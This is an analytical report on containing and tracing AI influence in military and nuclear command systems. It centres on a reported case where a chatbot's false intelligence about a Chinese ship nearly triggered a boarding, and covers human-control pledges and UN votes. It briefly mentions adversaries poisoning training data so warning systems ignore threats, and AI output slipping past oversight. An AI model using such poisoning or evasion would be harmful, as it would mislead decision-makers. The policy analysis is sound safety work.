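# Containing and Tracing AI Influence in Military and Nuclear Command Systems

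## How command systems turn information into decisions, and where AI enters

A military command system consists of the people, procedures, sensors, networks and software through which commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and pass on their orders. States with nuclear weapons control them through a stricter system, which shares much of its equipment and information with their other command systems. Over the past decade, armed forces have added artificial intelligence (AI) to many parts of these systems, chiefly to sort intelligence, find targets and draft documents. Several nuclear-armed governments have pledged that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the pledges do not cover how much AI may shape the information behind that decision.

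Containing AI means keeping it, or its effects, out of chosen parts of a command system, even though the parts constantly exchange information. Tracing it means finding out how much of a given report or recommendation came from an AI system. Both tasks concern AI influence, which is any effect of an AI system's output on what a person in the command structure believes or does, whether or not that person knows about it.

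### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An AI chatbot had produced this false claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four people who knew of it.

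The error began with an analyst at US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the country's commando forces. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest that had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) from government databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent the report out.

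That second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Just before the operation, officials examined the report, discovered that AI had generated it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding.

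CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, though a former senior US official quoted in the story thought the difference might not be large. The lesson depends on why officials took a second look, which is also unclear. If a standing rule required someone to check the sources before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late. But officials may have looked again only because one officer happened to feel uneasy, in which case luck stopped the operation and they might not catch the next false report.

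The evidence comes from CNN and its anonymous sources, and other outlets repeated the story without confirming it independently. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had no immediate comment for the news agency story that The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). But no one denies the story in these accounts. The sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Different organizations within the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures.

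In this story, a person asked the question, a person filed the report, and people sent up the aircraft. Software gave no orders, so a rule that only humans may order a boarding would have changed nothing.

### From sensors to orders

Command and control is the military's term for a commander's authority over forces and the means of exercising it. Orders travel down the chain of command, while information travels up. A satellite or an intercept station collects far more than anyone can read, so analysts reduce it to reports, and staff officers reduce the reports to a briefing for the commander. At each step, somebody chooses what to leave out. The commander who planned to stop the Chinese ship would normally have had no reason to see the manifest, only a report about it.

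Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, list the five functions that official American documents give:

- Situation monitoring: watching one's own forces and everyone else's, including for signs of an attack.
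- Planning: preparing options for the use of nuclear weapons before anyone needs them.
- Decision-making: the assessment and consultation in which a leader settles whether to use the weapons.
- Force direction: getting the decision to the crews as an order they can recognize as genuine, and getting them the order to stop.
- Force management: the daily business of staffing, training, supplying and maintaining the forces.

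The list helps readers interpret reports that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, because officials can truthfully use that description for very different programs. A program that predicts when a generator will fail belongs to force management. One that detects missile launches in satellite data belongs to situation monitoring, and its mistakes can reach a head of government within minutes.

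Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus through which people carry out those functions: the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and staff. In the United States it is a "system of systems". Saltini and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. They are spread across the Army, Navy, Air Force, combatant commands and other parts of the Defense Department. Much of NC3 dates from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing the old components. It has to keep the overall system running throughout, because any gap would weaken deterrence. The replacement program is also the main opportunity to introduce AI, because building new components around modern software is easier than converting old ones.

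Within NC3, strategic warning is the early detection of threats. Satellites, ground radars and airborne detectors collect signals, computers process them, and set protocols determine who receives an alert. At the next stage, decision support systems gather, combine and present information or options to commanders without deciding for them. Saltini and colleagues describe these systems as combining data from several sensors with intelligence reports and live communications to build one picture of the situation. Targeting systems use the output of both warning and decision support to update target lists and rank the targets.

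The intelligence reports in that description are easy to overlook, but they may be written by offices with no nuclear duties, using whatever tools those offices allow. They are prose, whereas a radar track comes from a machine that engineers have tested for one purpose.

Time pressure makes all of this harder. Launch on warning means ordering a retaliatory strike after sensors have reported incoming missiles and before the missiles land. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take half as long or less. Detecting the launch, assessing it and getting the president and advisers onto one call uses up much of that time, so the leader may have only a few minutes left to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six. A president deciding whether to launch on warning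 would not have time to trace a report back to its origins, as the officials who looked into the ship report did, so any tracing of what AI contributed would have to be complete before the call began.

### What people mean by AI

The word covers at least four sorts of software in this field, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation is the oldest kind. Programmers write conditions and responses, and the computer applies them. The same input always gives the same output, so an engineer can in principle trace any result back to the rule that produced it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that in missile warning, rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and passes the result to human operators, who validate it. Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred such software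 because they could predict and verify its behavior. It can still be wrong when it receives a signal that the programmers did not foresee.

A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories without hand-written rules. Developers show it many examples, such as images with and without a missile launcher, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. The classifier can then recognize patterns in pictures, sound or radar returns that no one could put into rules. Because it is limited by its examples, a classifier trained on desert footage may do badly over snow. Mishra and Reiner note that such narrow systems often need retraining when their task or environment changes and cannot carry knowledge from one field to another. A classifier's output is usually a label, often with a score, and a person who has the original image can look at it and disagree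 with the label.

Language models generate text. Developers train them on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions, summarize, translate and draft. The chatbots most people know are language models with a conversational interface. Many can also search a collection of documents and use the results in an answer, which is apparently what happened with the ship. An error can then be in a document, in the search that selected it, or in the sentence the model wrote from it, and the answer may look the same in each case. Because the output is ordinary prose, staff can paste it into a report with no visible sign that a model wrote it.

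An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. Most current agents run a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a database query, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task is finished. Several agents can divide a job and pass their results to each other. Special Operations Command's analyst asked one question and received one answer, but an agent on the same task might run dozens of queries that no person had thought to request. Reconstructing its conclusion would require a record of all of them.

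Real products mix these. A targeting system may use a classifier to find vehicles, rules to discard those near a hospital and a language model to write the summary. So an inspector can learn very little from the fact that a system "uses AI" until someone identifies its parts.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

The best-established American system is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US commands use to find and manage targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use classifiers to detect objects in drone video. Maven Smart System puts these detections and other intelligence on a map, and staff use it to move a possible target from first sighting through review to a strike. NATO bought a version in 2025. The system now uses language models as well as classifiers, so a single screen can show the output of both.

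The system with the widest reach is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The official purpose is paperwork. The department's release mentions planning, policy, logistics and administration (quoted in Air Force Personnel Center, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has strongly encouraged its use, writing to the whole force that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

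The models on GenAI.mil are cleared only for sensitive unclassified data, and users reach them over the department's nonclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. If CNN's account of the ship is right about the classified intercepts, the analyst probably either used a different tool or entered secret material into a system not cleared for it. Either possibility would concern anyone compiling an inventory of the AI in a command system. The tools in use can also change quickly. The Pentagon had planned to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, but after a dispute over the company's limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, it instead named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems. In late August 2026, a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. An inventory made in January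 would have been out of date by the spring and perhaps again by the fall.

AI agents are the newest addition and the hardest to define. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "structured decision options for commanders within seconds". Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

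It is unclear how much of this already works. The announcement uses the word "launched" but also promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, and the AI office, formally the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the project on its site as "AI agent development and experimentation". That sounds more like a program in trials with real commands than a finished tool for every commander. Other parts of the military are at a similar stage. The Army's cyber command has "mapped out" a whole network-defense team made of agents, including analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), but this is still a plan.

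Even so, command systems are clearly moving toward AI, and quickly. In September 2025 Mishra and Reiner wrote that military leaders could expect future systems to generate and compare several courses of action in seconds. Nine months later the Pentagon announced a project to do roughly that. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that AI-aided intelligence lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One (2026). In the same speech he worried that hostile actors with simple AI tools are wearing down leaders' confidence in digital information. CNN's story about his command's false report came out the following month.

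### Strategic Command's plans

None of the systems above is officially a nuclear one. The main public source on AI in nuclear command is US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, particularly the statement its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, gave to Congress in March 2025. He called AI "central" to modernizing NC3, as Saltini and colleagues report, and said he wanted it to collect and process data, share information quickly with allies, and improve decision support. In other remarks, he spoke of using it to get through the huge flow of surveillance data and give commanders a single picture much sooner.

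Mishra and Reiner observe that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly and referred only to new technologies for displaying information and analyzing data. By 2025 the tone had changed, and Strategic Command was asking for data scientists.

The same statement commits the command to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers telling the president what is going on as well as carrying out a launch order. But it only requires a person to be present, as one was at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship. It does not require that person to know which parts of the information came from AI, and it does not explain which actions count as critical.

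### Other nuclear-armed states

Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states' systems, and most of it concerns structure. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as similar to the American one, a vast and decades-old network under a single decision-maker. Its best-known automated part, Perimeter, is a rule-based system from the Soviet period, designed to get launch orders through if an attack had destroyed the leadership. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to convert, which should let it adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan keep control under bodies led by their prime ministers, with command centers close to the political leadership and fewer facilities, so losing one site would matter more. There is some evidence about AI in China. Patent applications show Chinese military researchers designing language-model tools to write open-source intelligence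 products and process satellite imagery, and one state-owned institute proposed in December 2024 to train a military model on everything from agents' reports to intercepts, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. Patent applications don't show that a working system exists, and these concern intelligence in general, with no stated link to nuclear forces. The evidence from Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has no stated nuclear link either. Its Gospel system, which Mishra and Reiner mention, turns battlefield data into tactical recommendations for conventional war.

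### Is AI already in NC3?

The Institute for Security and Technology published two primers about two months apart in 2025, both involving Mishra and Reiner, that could leave readers with different ideas of how established AI is in nuclear systems. The September primer opens by saying that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons systems "for decades". The July primer says the integration of cutting-edge AI is "highly likely" to be underway, which suggests something new and unconfirmed. Strategic Command's statement to Congress is more cautious than either. It refers to bridging "the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, implying that most of the adoption is still ahead.

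The sources disagree mostly because they mean different things by AI. The September primer includes the rule-based software in missile warning, so under its definition AI has been in use for a long time. The July primer's passage about what is likely refers to recent models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Strategic Command is writing about machine learning, which excludes the older rule-based software.

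| What counts as AI | Is it in US NC3? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any automation of judgment, including fixed rules | Yes, for decades | Missile warning software, as Mishra and Reiner describe it |
| Software that learns from data | Yes, at least in systems that feed warning | Pathfinder, a data-fusion tool at the US-Canadian air defense command |
| Language models and agents | Not publicly known; Saltini and colleagues think integration highly likely | Company partnerships with nuclear laboratories; Strategic Command's stated aims |

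Pathfinder, in the middle row, shows that what counts as part of NC3 is also uncertain. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) uses it to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which it previously kept in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner include Pathfinder among the uses of AI in NC3 because NORAD warns of nuclear attack. But NORAD also watches for stray aircraft and other non-nuclear threats, so someone who defines NC3 more narrowly could leave Pathfinder out and conclude that no machine learning has entered the system.

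The bottom row shows a disagreement about facts that definitions will not settle. Saltini and colleagues' case is weaker than "highly likely" suggests. They point to OpenAI's agreement to let cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories test its models, and to Anthropic's classified work with the Energy Department on what its models can do in the nuclear domain. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads, but they do not run the warning network or transmit the president's orders. A model that helps a physicist at Los Alamos is therefore weak evidence that Strategic Command uses one to summarize sensor data. Cotton's list of intended uses is better evidence, although it shows only intentions. However, both primers are more than a year old, and since then the Pentagon has made language models available to three million people and begun to connect agents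 to its intelligence systems. It would be surprising if the staffs who serve nuclear commanders used none of these tools, but no public document shows what they use.

Anyone who hears an official deny that there is AI in NC3 should therefore ask which kinds of software the denial covers and what the official counts as part of NC3. Nearly any definition of NC3 would exclude an intelligence report about a cargo ship, but decision-support systems for nuclear commanders take in intelligence reports.

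## Deciding what has to be contained

An official who promises to keep AI out of nuclear command could be promising any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

An authority boundary limits what AI may decide or carry out. It is usually a rule that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons. An inspector can check it by reading the launch procedures to confirm that every order requires a deliberate act by a person. The rule does not cover what that person has read beforehand.

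A system boundary limits where AI software may run and what it may connect to. A command might ban machine learning from its warning computers, or put those computers on a network with no link to the one where staff use chatbots. Checking that the boundary holds requires an inventory of programs and connections. Security engineers are familiar with this work, though it is laborious for an apparatus of more than 200 systems.

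An information boundary limits where AI outputs may go, including inside reports written by people. Once an analyst has copied a model's conclusion into a report, a scan of the receiving network will find no AI because only text has arrived, so an inspector has to learn how people produced the report.

Suppose a country bans all machine learning from its nuclear command center, connects the center to no outside network, and lets only the president order a launch. At an intelligence agency elsewhere, an analyst asks a language model to summarize intercepted messages from a rival's missile brigade. The messages concern a scheduled exercise, but the summary leaves that out and describes launchers leaving their garrison. The analyst has forty more messages to read and puts the summary into a report under the agency's name. A colleague cites the report in the daily assessment, an officer carries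 a printed copy into the command center, and the president hears that the rival is dispersing its missiles. The authority and system boundaries have held, but the information boundary has failed without anyone in the room knowing.

This is an indirect pathway, in which AI used outside the nuclear system affects a nuclear decision. The false report about the Chinese ship reached a conventional operation by a similar route.

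### What governments have promised

The broadest pledge dates from August 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use, as quoted in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit (last reviewed July 2026). The word "executing" sets an authority boundary, and "informing" partly sets an information boundary. But the three governments may not have had AI in mind. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran Project Maven, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the joint paper presents the commitment as long-standing policy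 and never mentions AI.

The Biden administration's October 2022 nuclear policy review turned the pledge into a promise of a human "in the loop", the source of Strategic Command's wording to Congress. In 2024, a summit on military AI in South Korea put the "informing and executing" language into its closing document, the Blueprint for Action. The three Western nuclear powers and Pakistan endorsed it.

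The same words appeared as a best practice in the original draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary practices that the US State Department drew up in 2023 for other governments to join. Shanahan notes that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sets only an authority boundary, so a president who acts on a briefing written entirely by AI would satisfy it. The statement is not binding, but as of July 2026 the Arms Control Association lists no other joint statement on this subject by American and Chinese leaders, including Donald Trump and Xi.

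The US Congress also chose narrow wording. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The section does not mention "informing" those decisions, so it does not put the wider commitment into statute. The factsheet cites no later authorization act on the point.

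The executive branch kept the wider wording but altered it. In its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference, published in May, the Trump administration promised that "in all cases" it would keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2022 text had covered all actions "critical to" informing and executing. Dropping "critical" would make the promise broader, because nobody could exempt an analysis by calling it minor. But the new text could also mean only that a human is involved somewhere in the process of informing, whereas the old text put one into every critical action. Which reading is right depends on the administration's practice, which the quoted passage does not describe.

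Other nuclear-armed states have made statements of their own, which the factsheet also collects.

| State and occasion | Operative words | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", regardless of any AI in its strategic systems | Authority |
| China, arms control white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control | Authority |
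| India, statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Authority |
| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Authority, possibly more |
| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Authority |

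The factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea, and none of the pledges it quotes defines a system boundary. The British strategy openly allows for AI inside strategic systems, and the other pledges don't address the question. These commitments are therefore not proof that a state keeps AI out of its NC3.

### The votes at the United Nations

In the fall of 2025, Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to take up the subject for the first time. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the Mexican draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained,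 according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens its operative part by demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. This covers the whole apparatus, whereas Biden and Xi had covered only one decision. But the demand expressly includes systems that integrate AI, so the Assembly assumed that AI may be part of them. The most specific passage urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", which is again an authority boundary. Concern about information appears only in the preamble, which mentions hallucinations, misleading outputs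 and the danger of "induced distortions in decision-making environments" but sets no limit on them.

Governments that had already promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western powers jointly objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They repeated the "informing and executing" pledge in the next sentence. Russia argued that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject among themselves first, and that governments could interpret any commitment differently because they share no definition of AI or of human control, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

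Russia's objection about definitions is convenient for Russia, but Switzerland, which voted yes, had a related complaint. Its delegate said the resolution neglects the specifics of human control in the nuclear field and is too vague about the follow-up, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the sponsors had made the resolution so much less ambitious in seeking agreement, and that the nuclear powers still did not support it. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities.

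The resolution is not binding and creates no new body, but it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026. A separate, wider resolution on military AI passed the committee by 166 to 5. The United States had supported its predecessor in 2024 but voted against this one, objecting that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The wider resolution resulted in a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

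By mid-2026 there were more pledges than in 2022 but no agreement on how to carry them out. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

### What "informing" would require

Of the operative words in the 2022 pledge, "informing" would broaden its requirement the most if a state took it literally. Hundreds of people and machines have filtered the material behind a president's briefing, and each step helps to inform the decision. On a strict reading, the pledge therefore requires human control and involvement in every upstream analysis that matters, including the summary of intercepted messages in the example above. A person would have to do more than forward the summary, because forwarding it is involvement without control.

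The word "critical" lets a government exempt minor analyses, but staff often can't tell in advance which ones are minor. A note on where a missile brigade has parked its trucks is routine in a quiet month, but if a crisis begins two months later, it may be the most important line in the briefing, and no one will have time to redo the work.

The term "in the loop" doesn't help much either. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, the weapon system must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". That works for firing a weapon, but an intelligence summary doesn't select or engage targets, so an analyst can't use the definition to work out what being in the loop means for informing a president.

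No public evidence shows that any state applies the strict reading, and some suggests that the United States does not. Missile-warning software has long interpreted sensor data before a human operator sees the result. In March 2026 the commander of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning are "now integral to" its mission and enable "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A year earlier, the command was still writing about a gap it had to bridge before adopting machine learning. The commander did not identify the data streams, and some may have nothing to do with nuclear warning. Still, interpreting data for a nuclear command is one way of informing it, and software does at least some of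 that interpretation.

The joint statement at the UN suggests the same interpretation for all three Western powers. If they believed that "informing" barred AI from upstream analysis, they probably would not have complained in the same paragraph that the resolution understated AI's benefits. The most likely working interpretation is that a human must stand somewhere between the machine's output and the president. That requirement is useful, but it would have allowed every step of the ship report.

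Under a middle reading, a named person would have to take responsibility for each product that goes into a nuclear assessment, and would need enough time and source material to disagree with it. A government could put this requirement in writing, and an inspector could check it. The factsheet does not record any of the governments it covers as having done so.

### How wide to draw the boundary

A wider boundary keeps out useful AI along with the dangerous kind. The simplest argument for letting AI in is that it could save time. If detecting and assessing a launch takes up most of a missile's half-hour flight, every minute saved could go to the leader who has to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that is generally wary of AI in nuclear weapons systems, accepts that AI could speed up early warning and improve attack characterization, the judgment of what kind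 of attack is under way. AI could also monitor the health of communications systems continuously during a crisis. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, adds that machine learning could reduce human error and bias when nuclear risk is greatest. If a classifier could tell a space launch from an attack more reliably than the existing software, banning it would mean more false alarms.

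Strategic Command's commander said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also saw potential for closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities, but integration adds routes between the two, which is a drawback for anyone worried about indirect pathways.

Opponents of wide adoption also start from speed. Kimball warns that a faster tempo may leave too little room for human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. NTI finds it hard to justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed when the weapons exist mainly to deter one. If AI delivers a warning three minutes sooner, the decision becomes safer when the president spends those minutes asking questions, but less safe when commanders come to expect an answer three minutes sooner. The technology doesn't determine which will happen, but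 a command could do so by rule, for instance by setting the decision deadline according to when the missiles would land, regardless of how fast the analysis is.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI would provide better warning. Developers lack data from real nuclear attacks on which to train a model. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system may perform well in simulations but struggle in real operations, and that an adversary could tamper with the training data to teach it to ignore particular threats. Such tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. These objections apply most strongly to AI in warning systems and less to software that predicts when a generator will fail.

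Shanahan shifts the focus away from the warning computers. He considers automated launch the gravest danger, but also well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". He worries more about risks that are harder to see, which a rule about launch authority would not address. Errors can cascade from one AI model to the next. AI used in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons can shape a nuclear decision without the decision-maker's knowledge. Language models can influence an assessment that nuclear planners later use, and agents can act across networks in ways that people struggle to predict.

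He wrote in his September 2025 article that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That judgment is dated because the models have improved a great deal since, but his argument about pathways doesn't depend on it. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but staff also use it more and check it less, and the remaining errors are harder to spot.

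The pattern of adoption supports him. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They found that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. They also saw modest progress on pledges, and called China's 2024 agreement with the United States a valuable first step. This combination is worrying because governments are making progress on the authority boundary, where AI use is growing least, while AI spreads fastest through intelligence and planning work, which only an information boundary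 would cover.

The authority boundary may not be as secure as this suggests, however. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), which Shanahan cites, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that a leader might want to hand a nuclear threat to a machine because doing so is dangerous, since a threat is easier to believe when its maker can no longer call it off. In survey experiments about an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia, given to British members of parliament and members of the public, they found that automated threats could be more credible than those that left the choice with a person. Answers to a survey are limited evidence of what leaders would do in a real crisis, but the result is a reason to keep the rule on launch authority in writing even while every government professes to agree with it.

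Almost nobody in this dispute proposes to exclude AI from everything that might reach a president. With language models available to three million Pentagon staff, such a ban would be nearly unenforceable, and it would discard good intelligence. Shanahan himself asks for detailed studies of where AI's influence travels and for disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options. He would prohibit AI outright where the studies show that the combined effects are bad enough. This suggests different rules for different parts of the system. AI should have no power to order nuclear use or issue launch orders. A machine-learning component should stay out of missile warning until its sponsors can show that it outperforms the software it would replace, including on events its developers did not foresee. For most upstream intelligence, the realistic aim is to know what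 AI contributed and to bar it only from a short list of products, such as the assessment that an attack is under way.

### Whether one state could check another's boundary

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles. It expired in early 2026 and never offered a model for inspecting software. Satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show what code runs there. An inspector might watch a crew turn its keys and confirm that a launch requires human action, but the host country could change the program the next day. No nuclear power would let a rival study its command network closely enough to rule out hidden automation, because the same knowledge would help the rival disable the network.

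That applies to an authority boundary or a system boundary. To verify an information boundary, foreign inspectors would have to see how the other side's intelligence agencies draft their reports, which no government would allow. States even dispute the vocabulary. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia opposed putting terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. Pakistan, explaining its abstention on resolution 80/23, objected that the text overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their systems and what they disclose about them.

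Unverified claims still matter, because rivals react to what they believe. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering loosening human oversight, could be destabilizing. Most proposals therefore call for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make intentions clearer without proving them.

Publishing national policy is the most modest of these. Resolution 80/23 urges states to do so and to inform international forums about how they implement it, as far as national security allows. Talks go further, and in 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Washington discuss AI's effect on crisis stability separately with Moscow and Beijing. A report from the European Leadership Network, a London-based group, proposes that officials discuss the retention of human control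 while unofficial experts work on practical ways to assure oversight. It also proposes a halt on high-risk AI in nuclear systems until governments agree on a framework for judging the risks. The State Department's arms control bureau supported that project and sponsored the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which proposes confidence-building measures in one chapter.

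A moratorium would be the most demanding of these steps and the hardest to trust, because no outsider can inspect the system boundary it sets. Publishing definitions would demand far less. Each government that has promised human involvement in "informing" a nuclear decision could state which products the word covers and what the responsible person must do before passing one on. Rivals would still have to take the answer on trust, but the state's own legislators and inspectors could hold it to its published definitions, because they can demand access that no foreign government will get.

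## Mapping where AI output travels

A legislator who wants to hold a government to what it has said about AI "informing" nuclear decisions first needs to know which AI systems feed those decisions. To find out, staff inventory every AI component in the command system and in the offices that supply it. They then map each component's output from one recipient to the next until it reaches a nuclear decision or stops.

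Listing the AI components is easier than tracing where their output goes. Each entry in the list should record what kind of software the component is, who maintains it, what data it takes in and who receives its output. A system's owner can probably name its direct users but may not know what they do with the results. With the false report about the Chinese ship, whoever ran the chatbot could have recorded one user, an analyst at Special Operations Command. Only the analyst could have added that the chatbot's answer had gone into a formal intelligence report, and only the report's readers could have added that commanders were planning to board the ship because of it.

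Inspectors can also trace backward from a decision. They can ask the officers who prepare a warning assessment to list every source they use, then find out what each of those sources relies on. This can reveal components that nobody listed, while following outputs forward shows how far a known component's errors could spread. If the two searches find different links, at least one of them has missed something.

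### How output gets from one place to another

A radar may serve both air defense and missile warning. If the air defense staff install a trained filter that removes flocks of birds, the warning staff will receive tracks that AI has already filtered, even though nobody has changed the software in their own center.

Shared databases preserve AI output after people have forgotten its origin. A classifier might enter a vehicle as a probable missile launcher with a score of 0.6. A year later, a planner might retrieve the entry on a screen that doesn't display scores, after the people who knew software had made the identification have moved to other jobs.

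Staff on a shared network can use AI output for purposes its makers never considered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists worried about this where conventional and nuclear forces share systems. They noted that a model can spread into other parts of the network without any agency of its own. The network itself may also contain AI, such as a program that ranks incoming messages by urgency. This affects what a watch officer reads first, even though the program doesn't change the messages.

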